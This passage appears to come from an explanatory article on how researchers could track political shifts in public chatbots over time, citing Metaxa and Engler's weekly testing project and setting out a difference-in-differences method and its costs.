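Even a well-documented shift could have several causes. Companies might have changed their public chatbots in response to the order or to copy a successful rival, or they might have changed the models' politics by accident while training them to write better code. Two surveys a year apart can't distinguish these explanations, because all three could produce the same difference.

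Metaxa and Engler, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, therefore propose testing chatbots daily or weekly and keeping a public record of the answers. Their own project, AI Watchman, tests chatbots on hundreds of topics each week. In September 2025 it recorded a rise in GPT-5's refusals on abortion while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication. The rate returned to normal a week later. A yearly survey would probably have missed this change, or made it look lasting if run that week.

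Metaxa and Engler acknowledge that the change coinciding with the debate doesn't prove OpenAI reacted to it. Knowing the date of a change still narrows down the possible causes.

| Possible cause | What weekly records should show |
|---|---|
| The order | Federal suppliers change around its key dates, and other developers don't |
| Copying a rival | One company changes first, and others follow as it gains users |
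| Ordinary retraining | Changes coincide with new models and go in different directions |
| An edited system prompt | Answers change suddenly between model releases |

For the order, researchers could compare developers that sell to American agencies with developers that don't, such as DeepSeek. Let V be the average position of the first group and N that of the second, before (1) and after (2) the order. The estimated effect of the order is:

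(V₂ − V₁) − (N₂ − N₁)

If the suppliers moved 0.3 points to the right and the other companies moved 0.2, only the 0.1 difference would be evidence that the order had an effect. The method assumes that both groups would have moved by the same amount without the order. It would underestimate the effect if the other companies copied the suppliers, for instance by training on their models' outputs. With only a handful of companies in each group, one unusual model like Grok could also dominate the result.

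The testing would be expensive. Metaxa and Engler found that each prompt needs 15 to 25 repetitions for a reliable result. A weekly test of six models on 200 questions, each asked 20 times in one language, would produce 24,000 answers each time, or about 1.25 million a year. Metaxa and Engler want developers to give researchers cheaper access and legislators to protect researchers from lawsuits by the companies they study.

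Researchers studying the order itself have to rely on the questions that someone happened to ask before July 2025. They could prepare better for later changes, such as the renewal of xAI's federal contract around March 2027.
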